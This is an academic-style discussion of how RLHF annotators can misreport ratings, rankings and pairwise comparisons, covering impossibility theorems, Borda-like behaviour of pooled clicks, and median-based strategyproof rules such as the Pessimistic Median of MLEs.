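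One of the two gaps in this part of the draft's proof is that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe strategyproof rules as lotteries over dictatorial and duple rules, whereas Gibbard allows all unilateral rules, not just dictatorial ones. For instance, a rule could toss a coin between Annotator 1's first and second choices. This rule is strategyproof and selects the compromise half the time, so its average total is about 5.5, or 55% of the optimum. The election therefore does not establish the bound for this rule.

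The other gap is that Gibbard requires honesty to be the best choice for every set of utilities that fits a ranking, while the construction assigns just one set to each ranking. This matters only when chance is involved, because a ranking already determines which of two certain outputs a voter prefers. Suppose a learner uses Annotator 1's reported rewards to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.99 and 0 to them, they prefer B. If the values are 1, 0.1 and 0, they prefer the coin toss. Reporting honestly gets them the option they prefer in both cases, so the learner is strategyproof. But the voting rule built from it receives only the ranking A, B, C, assigns B a value of 0.99, and picks B. An annotator who values B at 0.1 would do better to submit A, C, B. The voting rule is therefore not strategyproof in Gibbard's sense, and the theorem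 on chance doesn't apply to it.

The $1/k$ limit still holds under the draft's definitions, for a simpler reason. Suppose there are ten annotators and ten outputs. Each annotator has a different favourite output, which gives them a reward of 0.001, and the other nine give them 0. The ten outputs' probabilities add up to 1, so at least one annotator, say Annotator 10, gets their favourite at most 10% of the time. Now suppose that Annotator 10's favourite is worth 1 to them instead of 0.001. A strategyproof learner can't respond by giving that output more often, because then an Annotator 10 whose true reward was 0.001 would gain by reporting 1. The best possible total reward is now 1, but the learner achieves at most about 0.101. As the 0.001 rewards are made smaller, the largest share of the best total that the learner can achieve falls toward 1/10.

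This argument needs no theorem about voting, and it shows more clearly where the welfare loss comes from. A strategyproof rule can't give more weight to people who care more, because anyone can pretend to care more. The argument does depend on annotators who hardly care about any output. The draft's definitions allow such annotators because they set a maximum length for the reward parameter but no minimum. If every annotator's favourite output must be worth 1, neither this argument nor the draft's proof establishes what a randomized strategyproof rule can achieve.

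The number of outputs also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 annotators, four outputs and no negative rewards. A developer who ignored the annotators and chose an output uniformly at random would achieve at least a quarter of the optimum on average, since the best output would come up a quarter of the time. This rule is strategyproof because reports don't affect it, and its guarantee is far better than the 1/1,000 available to deterministic rules. For randomized rules, the $1/k$ limit therefore requires at least as many outputs as annotators. A chatbot easily has that many possible outputs, but the constructions also need a separate feature for every output, and a reward model with only a few features could not represent such varied tastes.

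### When the bound does not apply

Kleine Buening and colleagues added the words "in the worst case" to the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS 2025. The ten-annotator election shows why this qualification matters. If the rule had followed any of the other nine annotators, it would have selected B, the best output. If it followed an annotator drawn at random, the average total would be 9.09, which is 91% of the optimum. The 90% loss arises only when the rule follows someone whose taste nobody else shares, and the theorem does not establish how often that would happen with real annotators.

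An and Du object more generally that impossibility results of this kind don't account for how real data are distributed, and so can rule out mechanisms that would work well in practice. That is fair, but a developer who faces strategic annotators still has some reason to worry about the worst case, because those annotators choose what to report and their past data may be a poor guide to what they will do under a new rule.

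The bound also depends on allowing annotators to have any possible preferences. Suppose the only question is how cautious the model should be, and each annotator likes a level less the further it is from their ideal. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains. Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the outcomes rather than the preferences. They assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, so annotators can in effect settle each one separately. The elections in their proof violate this assumption, because a model that gives A more often must give the other outputs less often.

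Developers could also avoid the limit by using payments, since the theorem covers only rules without them, or by tolerating a small gain from lying. In the example with ten weak preferences, an annotator whose favourite is worth 0.001 can never gain more than 0.001 by faking a strong preference. A developer willing to accept that gain could always choose Annotator 10's favourite when Annotator 10 reports that it is worth 1, and the argument for the limit would no longer hold.

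### Welfare lost when everyone is honest

A trained model can fall far short of the best possible welfare even if no annotator misreports. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users with different tastes who each make comparisons according to their own Bradley–Terry model. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the trained model's average utility, so a distortion of 10 means that the model achieves a tenth of the optimum in the worst case. This loss arises because a comparison records which output someone prefers but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it.

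Suppose six annotators value output A at 2 and B at 0, while four value A at 0 and B at 10. The total value is 12 for A and 40 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the six pick A 88% of the time and the four pick B almost every time. If the developer pools their choices, A gets 53% of them and therefore the higher fitted reward. A model that always gives the output with the higher reward then achieves a total value of 12, which is 30% of the optimum.

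Nobody in this example has lied, and the four who lose out could not gain by lying, because they already pick B as consistently as anyone can. Making the rule strategyproof would not help them either. Under majority vote, which is strategyproof here, A would win six to four.

Comparisons do carry some information about how strongly people prefer an output, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If the six valued A at only 0.2 and the four valued B at 1, A would get 44% of the clicks and B would rightly win. But once the difference in reward reaches about 5, an annotator picks the same output more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference barely changes the data.

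Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that pooled clicks rank outputs as the Borda count does, even with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores. An output that most people mildly prefer can therefore beat one that a minority strongly prefers. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning, which trains the model on pairwise preferences without first turning them into scores, achieves optimal welfare guarantees. These guarantees assume that annotators report honestly, so they offer no protection against misreporting.

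A developer could recover some of the missing information by asking annotators how strongly they feel, or by fitting separate weights to each person. But annotators with a stake in the outcome could then exaggerate, like the annotator who faked a passion for emoji. The $1/k$ limit applies even to a learner with unlimited clicks from every annotator. Such a learner could work out exactly how strongly each person claims to feel, but giving stronger claims more weight would reward people for making them up.

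## How ratings, comparisons and rankings differ in manipulability

How far an annotator can exaggerate depends partly on whether the developer asks for a score out of ten, a ranking of several outputs, or a click on the better of two. Scores leave obvious room for exaggeration. Clicks leave much of that room too, even though each click only picks the better output, because developers combine thousands of them into one reward model.

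### Ratings

Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer sets the model's caution to the average. Their ideal levels are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and each annotator prefers levels closer to their own ideal. If they all rate honestly, the average is 4.2.

The annotator whose ideal is 7 can raise the average to 4.8 by rating 10. The one whose ideal is 5 can do better still, because a rating of 9 brings the average to exactly 5. In general, if there are $n$ annotators and the others' ratings add up to $S$, an annotator with ideal $b$ should report

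$$s = nb - S$$

or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. This is a simple case of a formula that Renault and Trannoy (2003) derived in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, where they studied, among other things, tax systems that let people choose which public service their own taxes pay for.

The formula uses only the sum of the other ratings, so the annotator doesn't need to know what each of the others wants. A rough guess of the sum is often enough. For example, the annotator whose ideal is 7 should rate 10 whenever the other four ratings average less than 6.25.

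If all five annotators keep adjusting to one another, the ratings settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, with an average of 5, and nobody can gain by changing their rating. Renault and Trannoy prove that averaging always leads to a single equilibrium outcome. People whose ideal is above that outcome give the highest rating, people whose ideal is below it give the lowest, and only people whose ideal equals it may choose something in between. The developer therefore learns which side of 5 each annotator is on, but not how far away.

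Exaggerated ratings don't always produce a worse result than honest ones, since exaggerations in opposite directions partly cancel out. In this example, the total distance between the outcome and the five ideals falls slightly, from 10.8 to 10. But if the ideals are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average rises from 1.8 to 3 and the total distance grows from 5.2 to 6. The three annotators who want less caution can't report below 0, while the two who want more can report well above their ideals.

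*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) finds that discarding the highest and lowest ratings, as some sports do with judges' scores, mostly fails to prevent misreporting. If two annotators rate 10 and the developer discards one of those ratings, the other still counts. In the paper's model, which also lets groups of people coordinate, everyone except possibly one person still gives a rating at an end of the scale unless the developer discards all but the median rating. Trimming worked slightly better in the laboratory experiment, which used groups of five. Participants with extreme ideals moved somewhat closer to honesty as the trimming increased, but misreporting remained widespread until only the median counted.

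People exaggerate less consistently when the best lie is hard to work out. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects, much as annotators might divide 100 points among three outputs. When the experimenters averaged the proposals, participants tended to propose extreme divisions in cases where this was plainly the best strategy, and did so less in harder cases. None of the 288 group decisions made by averaging matched what honest proposals would have produced. But only eight matched the equilibrium the researchers expected, so theory predicts the direction of the lies better than the exact result.

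The same problem can arise with factual judgments. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an expert panel that averages its members' estimates of a quantity. A member who wants a higher average has a reason to overstate their own estimate.

### Rankings and the Borda count

When annotators rank several outputs, the developer can turn each position into points. With four outputs, the Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last.

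Suppose three annotators rank the outputs A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. Output A gets 13 points and B gets 12, so A wins. One of the two who prefer B now submits B, C, D, A, placing B's strongest rival last. A loses two points, and B wins by 12 to 11.

| Output | All honest | One annotator places A last | Everyone places their main rival last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 6 |
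| C | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows the danger of this kind of lie. If all five annotators lie this way, C wins, even though they all truly rank C third.

To lie effectively here, an annotator needs to know which output is the main rival and roughly how close the contest is. If A had been three points ahead, one annotator's lie would not have changed the result. This may be why *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) found surprisingly little manipulation in laboratory elections that used the Borda count. Even participants who knew the others' preferences manipulated little, but manipulation became significantly more common when participants also knew how the others had voted. An annotator who sees only their own tasks has much less information than those participants, but one who works on the same kind of task for months may learn which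 outputs usually win.

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures a lie by the number of extra honest votes that would help the voter as much. In the example, the annotator who put A last would have needed two extra honest ballots to make B win outright. If this number has a limit that holds for any number of voters, offering each voter enough extra honest ballots would make honesty the best choice. Some rules that follow majorities have no such limit. Under these rules, someone in an election with three voters could still gain by lying, however many extra ballots honest voters received.

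### Lederer's impossibility theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that pick a single winner, but a reward model ranks all the outputs. Lederer (2026) shows in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that in most cases no strategyproof rule exists for producing a complete ranking either.

A theorem of this kind requires a rule for which of two final rankings an annotator prefers. Lederer assumes that annotators prefer the one closer to their own ranking by Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of outputs that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D is at distance 1 from B, A, C, D and at distance 6 from D, C, B, A.

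A rule for combining rankings is anonymous if it treats all annotators alike, and unanimous if it ranks one output above another whenever every annotator does. These conditions are mild, but no rule that meets both is strategyproof when there are five or more outputs and an even number of annotators, or exactly four outputs and a number of annotators divisible by four.

Lederer proved the smallest cases by computer. Two annotators can rank five outputs in 14,400 ways, and a rule has to choose one of 120 final rankings for each. Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies them all. A short argument extends this result to larger cases. A suitable rule for six outputs could be turned into one for five by having every annotator put the same extra output last, and a suitable rule for four annotators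 could be turned into one for two by counting each annotator twice. A separate proof-checking program verified the whole theorem.

The exceptions involve few outputs. With three or fewer, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's rankings, is strategyproof. Suitable rules also exist for four outputs and three or five annotators. With five or more outputs and an odd number of annotators, at least three, the impossibility returns if the rule must also rank one output above another whenever all but one annotator do. This is a weak requirement when there are hundreds of annotators.

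With four outputs, even the Kemeny rule can reward some odd lies. In one of Lederer's examples, five annotators submit these rankings:

1. A, B, C, D
2. C, D, A, B
3. D, B, A, C
4. B, C, D, A
5. A, D, C, B

The rule returns D, A, B, C, which disagrees with the fourth annotator's true ranking, B, C, D, A, on four pairs. If that annotator swaps their top two and submits C, B, D, A, the rule returns C, D, A, B, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three pairs. An annotator needs detailed knowledge of the other rankings to find such a lie, but needs almost no such knowledge to push an average up or down.

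### How much a lie can gain

A rule that isn't strategyproof might still be acceptable if annotators could gain very little by lying. Lederer measures this gain with the incentive ratio. An annotator's utility is the number of pairs on which the final ranking agrees with their true ranking. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which lying can multiply this utility, across all possible sets of rankings. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof. In the Kemeny example, lying raised the annotator's utility from 2 to 3, so Kemeny's incentive ratio is at least 1.5.

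| Rule | Incentive ratio with $m \geq 4$ outputs | With 4 outputs | With 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including Borda | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Distance rules other than Kemeny | $m(m-1)/2$ | 6 | 45 |
| Kemeny rule | Between $m(m-1)/2-m$ and $m(m-1)/2$ | 2 to 6 | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | $m-2$ | 2 | 8 |

Scoring rules give points for positions and add them up. Distance rules resemble the Kemeny rule but can penalize large disagreements more heavily, for instance by squaring each distance.

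The word "unlimited" makes the scoring rules look worse than they are. The ratio is infinite whenever an annotator who agrees with the honest result on no pairs can gain even one, because the calculation then divides by zero. But Lederer shows that for rules like Borda, where every position is worth a different number of points, the gain in such cases can reach about $m^2/4$ pairs. With ten outputs, that is about 25 of the 45 pairs, which is a serious manipulation.

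The Minimal Compromise rule, which ranks outputs by the worst position any annotator gives them, has the lowest ratio in the table. No unanimous rule that scores each output by how often it appears in each position can have a lower ratio. But a single annotator can give an output the lowest possible score by putting it last. If every output is last on somebody's list, they all tie, and a fixed tie-breaking order decides the whole ranking. This would often happen with hundreds of annotators and ten outputs. Annotators would then gain nothing by lying, but most of the honest rankings would have no effect on the result either.

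### Why pooled clicks behave like the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooling annotators' pairwise comparisons in RLHF ranks the outputs by their Borda scores, even though the developer never asks for a ranking or awards points.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give in their 2026 survey is short. Suppose the developer compares all pairs of $m$ outputs equally often and can give each output any reward. At the best fit, every output $y$ satisfies

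$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the outputs and an output counts as tied with itself. The left side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model expects $y$ to win. The right side is the share that it actually wins, which is its Borda score on a different scale. Because the left side increases with $r(y)$, and does so in the same way for every output, the output with the larger share of wins must have the larger reward.

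Suppose the five annotators from the Borda example click according to their rankings. Output A wins 87% of its comparisons with other outputs and B wins 80%, so A gets the higher reward. (A small penalty on large rewards keeps the fit finite when some outputs never lose to others.) If one annotator instead clicks as if their ranking were B, C, D, A, then A's share drops to 73% and B overtakes it. This annotator lies only about whether A is better than C and D. They answer the comparison between A and B honestly, and A still wins it by three to two.

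Adding weak outputs makes this lie more effective. Suppose there are ten outputs, everyone ranks A and B above the other eight, and nine of eleven annotators prefer A to B. If one of the two who prefer B falsely ranks A last, A falls from 97 Borda points to 89 and loses to B, which has 90.

Language models easily produce this situation because they tend to write many slightly different versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to count near-duplicates less when fitting the reward model, so that arbitrary duplicates don't distort the rewards. This would also leave less room for this kind of lie. If the eight weak outputs were all versions of one answer, and the developer counted them roughly as one, A would lose only about one point and the lie would fail.

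Many developers first reduce the clicks on each pair to a majority verdict. This turns the fit into the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks outputs by how many others they beat. In both examples A beats every other output by majority, and one annotator's lies about the weak outputs can't change that. The Copeland rule is not strategyproof either. Whenever the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking, it returns that ranking, and Lederer proved that no rule with this property is strategyproof with four outputs and at least three annotators. Taking majorities also requires several people to judge the same pair, which costs more than giving each pair to one annotator.

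### How strength of feeling gets back into clicks

Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can produce the same data as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell such populations apart. The time an annotator takes to click can also indicate how strongly they feel.

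If a developer uses this extra information, annotators gain new ways to exaggerate, such as clicking quickly to seem certain. They can already exaggerate through repeated clicks, without any timing data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator whose rewards for two outputs differ by 0.2 honestly picks the better one about 55% of the time. Over 100 similar comparisons, the preferred kind of output gains a lead of about ten clicks. If the annotator always picks that kind, the lead is 100, so a mild preference counts ten times as much even though every click agrees with what the annotator really prefers.

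Each annotator's influence is still limited, because nobody can contribute more than one click per comparison. The annotator who loved emoji could do so much damage because the developer fitted separate weights to each person and then added them up. When clicks are pooled, an annotator whose choices are perfectly consistent has no more influence than any other consistent annotator.

Annotators can also exploit the way a reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to others. Suppose the model has a single weight for whether an answer takes a side, and uses it on all political subjects. Ten annotators each make one comparison on each of ten subjects, and balanced answers win by 52 clicks to 48. One of these annotators wants the model to take a side on rent caps but stay balanced on the other nine subjects, so their honest clicks are one for taking a side and nine for balance. If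 they click for taking a side all ten times, taking a side wins by 57 to 43 and the weight changes sign.

Giving false answers on the other nine subjects benefits an annotator who cares more about rent caps than about those nine combined. The false answers let them express how strongly they feel about rent caps. If each subject had a separate reward, the nine false clicks would not have affected the reward for rent caps.

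Shared weights can also produce wrong rankings when every annotator is honest. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a fitted linear reward model may rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The model fits all the comparisons with the same few weights, so getting a unanimous comparison wrong can improve its fit to the others.

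### Accuracy against manipulability

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to honest numerical ratings by least squares learns the average utility of each output. This is a clear advantage of ratings, because a majority with mild preferences need not outvote a minority that cares much more. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students, but poorer students rely on that information.

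Suppose 80% of users are well off and rate an answer about the grants 4 and an alternative 5, while the other 20% rate them 10 and 0. The grants answer wins on average rating, 5.2 to 4, though it would lose 80 to 20 on clicks. But if the well-off users realize this, they can rate the grants answer 0 and the alternative 10. The averages then become 2 and 8, the same split as the clicks, so the ratings protect the poorer students only if the majority rates honestly.

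People also find ratings hard to give, even when they have no strategic reason to misreport. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they asked some of 100 people for numbers and the rest for comparisons, then converted the numbers into comparisons to check which method was more accurate. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks and took less time.

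| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The tagline task is the closest of these to judging a chatbot's writing. It had no correct answer, so its error figures show how often people disagreed. The difference in this task was only two percentage points. The experiment is also old, and none of its tasks involved reading two long answers from a language model, which can take much more effort than comparing two circles.

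A comparison gives only a yes or no, while a numerical answer can carry much more information, so having fewer errors per answer doesn't necessarily make comparisons the better format. Shah and colleagues found in a mathematical analysis that comparisons give better overall estimates only if their errors are sufficiently rare. They advise trying both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. That would be a sensible test for annotators who are honest but imprecise. It would reveal much less about annotators with a stake in the model, because they have no reason to lie on test questions such as the area of a circle.

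## Median rules that limit the gain from exaggeration

Suppose three annotators give weights of −1, 0.5 and 2 to a chatbot's caution, where a negative weight means wanting less of it. The mean weight is 0.5. If the first annotator clicks as if their weight were −10, the mean drops to −2.5, and a developer who trains on the mean will make the chatbot less cautious instead of more. The median is also 0.5, but it stays there however low the first annotator goes. That annotator can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.5, which moves it further from their true weight of −1.

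### Moulin's theorem

The median resists exaggeration when preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie on a line, each person has one favourite, and options on either side of it get worse for that person with distance. Someone whose ideal level of caution is 7 prefers 6 to 5 and 8 to 9, but the definition doesn't determine whether they prefer 5 or 8.

Single-peaked preferences rule out some of the rankings that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs. If the choice is between low, medium and high caution, nobody with them ranks medium last, so two of the six possible rankings never occur. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that, under single-peaked preferences, choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategyproof, and that the median would beat any other option in a majority vote.

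Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules are strategyproof when people report only their favourite. He proved that any such rule that treats everyone alike and never picks an option when everyone prefers another must take the median of the real ballots and some fixed ones, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Later writers call the fixed ballots phantom votes.

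In the rating example, the five annotators' ideal levels of caution were 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, so the plain median is 5. If the current level is 3 and the developer wants to change it only when there is strong agreement, the developer could add four phantom votes at 3. The median of the nine numbers is then 3, and it changes only if all five annotators want a higher level or all five want a lower one. Honesty is still every annotator's best choice, because the phantom votes don't depend on the annotators' reports.

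*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) establishes versions of Moulin's results for any subset of the line, so a developer may offer only a few settings. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) also covers several dimensions if preferences are separable, meaning that a person's favourite level of one feature does not depend on the levels of the others. Most of the difficulty in applying the median to RLHF comes from a similar condition.

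### Strategyproof regression

Moulin's voters all judge the same thing, whereas annotators judge different outputs and the developer fits one model to all their judgments. Research on strategyproof regression studies a simple version of this problem. Each participant has publicly known features, reports one private number, and wants the fitted model's prediction for their own case to be close to their true number. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the clothing chain Zara, which used store managers' requests to forecast demand. The managers often inflated their requests for popular items when stock was scarce.

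Suppose three annotators each rate a different answer. The answers contain one, two and two worked examples, and the honest ratings are 4, 4 and 3. The developer predicts each rating by multiplying the number of worked examples by a single slope. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the slope that minimizes the total squared error. Here that slope is 2, so the third annotator's answer gets a predicted rating of 4 instead of the 3 they think it deserves. If they report 0.75 instead of 3, the slope falls to 1.5 and the prediction is exactly 3.

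If the developer minimizes the total absolute error instead, the slope from honest reports is again 2, but it stays at 2 when the third annotator reports 0.75 or any other number below 4. Minimizing absolute error generalizes the median as least squares generalizes the mean. With no features, the two methods return the median and the mean, respectively.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved in 2010 that this method is strategyproof when each participant supplies one data point. Chen, Podimata and colleagues extended it to weighted errors in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) and added a new family of rules based on existing "resistant line" methods from statistics. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant-line rule.

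Using the median reduces accuracy, though. If 51 annotators report 0 and 50 report 1, the median is 0 and its total squared error is 50, compared with about 25 for the mean. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) treats the choice between mean and median as a statistical problem and measures how well truthful rules estimate a population's mean.

Huang and colleagues settled how bad this can get. For a model with $d$ coefficients, they minimize

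$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\;\lvert y_i-\langle x_i,\beta\rangle\rvert$$

where $y_i$ is a participant's report, $x_i$ their features and $\beta$ the coefficients. The number $\tau_i$, called leverage, measures how strongly the model can move its prediction for that participant. The total squared error is then at most $d+1$ times the least-squares optimum. No strategyproof rule can promise less, even if it chooses at random among other strategyproof rules. Before this, the best known guarantee was a factor equal to the number of participants.

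Randomizing can help if honesty only has to be each participant's best strategy on average. With no features, the developer can toss a coin to decide whether to use the mean or one participant's report, drawn at random. Among $n$ participants, someone who exaggerates by 1 moves the mean by at most $1/n$ in their favour, but a random draw picks their report with probability $1/n$, which leaves the result 1 away from their true view. Exaggerating therefore gains them nothing on average, and the worst-case factor drops from 2 to 1.5. This works for people who want to minimize their expected absolute error. For those who care about squared error, Huang and colleagues prove that randomizing doesn't improve the worst case.

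A factor of $d+1$ is much less severe than the $1/k$ limit when a few features describe thousands of people. But the factor applies to squared error, and it assumes that each participant cares only about the prediction for their own case, while an annotator with a stake cares about everything the trained model writes.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to annotators who report their preferences through comparisons and care about the final model. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ known features and takes $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ annotators.

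It begins by fitting each annotator separately. The estimate $\hat\theta_i$ is the list of weights that makes annotator $i$'s clicks most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Since a limited number of clicks can't pin the weights down exactly, the algorithm then builds a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the clicks:

$$C_i=\left\{\theta:\ \lVert\theta-\hat\theta_i\rVert_{\Sigma_i}\le f\right\},\qquad f\approx\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

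Here $\delta$ is the risk the developer accepts that some honest annotator's true weights fall outside their set. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how the two outputs differed in the comparisons that annotator $i$ saw, and $\lVert v\rVert_{\Sigma}$ means $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. With a single feature, the set is the interval $\hat\theta_i\pm f/s$, where $s$ is the typical difference in that feature between the two outputs. The interval is narrower when the outputs differ more.

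Next come the medians. The algorithm picks one list of weights from each annotator's set and takes the median of each feature's weights separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians, $\mathcal{C}$. The last step chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle$$

where $z_\pi$ is the list of average feature values in the outputs that policy $\pi$ produces.

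With the earlier weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, confidence intervals that extend 0.3 in each direction give plausible medians from 0.2 to 0.8. All are positive, so if the developer can set average caution anywhere between −1 and 1, average caution is set to 1, the maximum. If the intervals extend 0.6, the plausible medians run from −0.1 to 1.1. More caution might then be slightly harmful and less caution might be very harmful, so leaving caution at 0 gives the best worst-case outcome.

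### How much a lie can still gain

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly and could set every feature independently, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. The best policy would set each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. An annotator who agrees with that sign already gets what they want on the feature, and one who disagrees can't change it by exaggerating, because making their weight more extreme doesn't move the median.

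Under uncertainty, an annotator can still gain a little by exaggerating. In the last example, the annotator with weight 0.5 wants more caution, but wide intervals leave the model at 0. If they clicked like someone with weight 1, their interval would shift to between 0.4 and 1.6, all the plausible medians would be positive, and the model would move to 1. Their true utility would rise from 0 to 0.5.

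Kleine Buening and colleagues bound such gains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\lVert z_\pi\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

by misreporting, where $c$ is a constant. The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly annotator $i$'s comparisons cover the range of things a model could be trained to do. With one feature between −1 and 1, it equals $1/s$. If the paired outputs typically differ by 1 in caution, $\kappa_i$ is 1. If they differ by only 0.1, it is 10, and the developer needs 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

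Most theory about learning from a fixed dataset requires the data to cover only the best policy well. Here the comparisons must cover every policy well, because a lie could steer the model towards any of them. Annotators can't worsen the coverage of their own data by lying, because it depends on which outputs they see, not which they choose. A developer who settles for a truthful equilibrium needs the data to cover only the policy that results when everyone is honest.

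The constant grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible reward, because clicks give little information about the exact size of strong preferences. By the formula in the March 2025 draft, raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 makes the constant about 30 times larger. Offsetting that increase would take nearly 900 times as many labels.

With one feature, an annotator can gain only a little by exaggerating. If the annotator's whole interval lies on one side of zero, their honest clicks have the same effect as their exact weight would. If the interval contains zero, their true weight can't exceed its width, so the feature matters too little to them for exaggeration to gain much. The draft's proof for several features is less convincing. At one step it assumes the chosen policy maximizes annotator $i$'s own worst-case reward, but the algorithm maximizes the worst case for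 the median. The one-feature argument would still work, feature by feature, if the developer used a separate interval for each weight instead of the draft's joint confidence set.

### What the median costs in welfare

Suppose now that everyone is honest. Let $W$ be average utility and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it. The draft's bound on the lost welfare, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

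$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\lVert z_{\pi^*}\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$$

The first term is for the gap between the median weights, which the algorithm uses, and the mean weights, which determine welfare. The second is for errors in the estimated weights, multiplied by the worst coverage of the optimal policy in any annotator's data. Ignoring the logarithms, more data changes the bounds as follows:

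| Change | Limit on the gain from lying | Gap between median and mean | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the labels per annotator | Halves | No change | Halves |
| Four times the annotators, same labels each | No change | Halves | Quadruples |

The bottom right entry is odd because hiring more annotators shouldn't make the estimates worse. With 10 features, 100 annotators, and the constants, logarithms and coverage set to 1, the first term is about 0.32. Each annotator would have to provide a million labels to bring the second term down to the same size.

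That figure includes a factor of $k$ because the proof swaps the estimated weights for the true ones, one annotator at a time, and adds up all $k$ errors. But if no annotator's weight on a feature is off by more than 0.1, the median can't be off by more than 0.1 either, however many annotators there are. A more careful argument replaces the factor $k$ with one that depends on the number of features.

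The first term has a worse problem, which is that the median ignores how extreme a report is, even when the report is sincere. Suppose the annotator who reported −10 meant it. The median still favours more caution, which gives the three annotators an average utility of −2.5, while less caution would give them 2.5. The draft deals with such cases by assuming that weights are drawn independently from one distribution without extreme outliers. It states a lemma that, under this assumption, the median approaches the mean as annotators are added.

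The lemma is false for lopsided distributions. If 60% of people have weight 0.5 and 40% have weight −1, the median of a large sample is 0.5 while the mean is −0.1. The algorithm then picks more caution, welfare is −0.1 instead of 0.1, and hiring more annotators does not close the gap. Polarized opinion can break the lemma even when it is symmetric. If half the annotators are at −0.5 and half at 1.5, small chance differences in the sample determine which group the median comes from. The lemma does work for bell-shaped opinion, where most people are near the middle, but it is much less reassuring for a topic like rent caps. When opinion is bell-shaped and there are enough labels, the algorithm approaches the best possible welfare and so avoids the $1/k$ limit.

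Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider annotators who report whatever serves them best. Such annotators might exaggerate the size of a weight but would never reverse its sign, since that can only hurt them. Exaggeration can lower welfare, although the draft argues that it cannot. For example, with sincere weights of −10, 0.5 and 2 and intervals that extend 0.6, honest clicks leave both caution and average utility at 0. If the annotator with weight 0.5 clicks as if it were 1, caution rises to 1 and average utility falls to −2.5.

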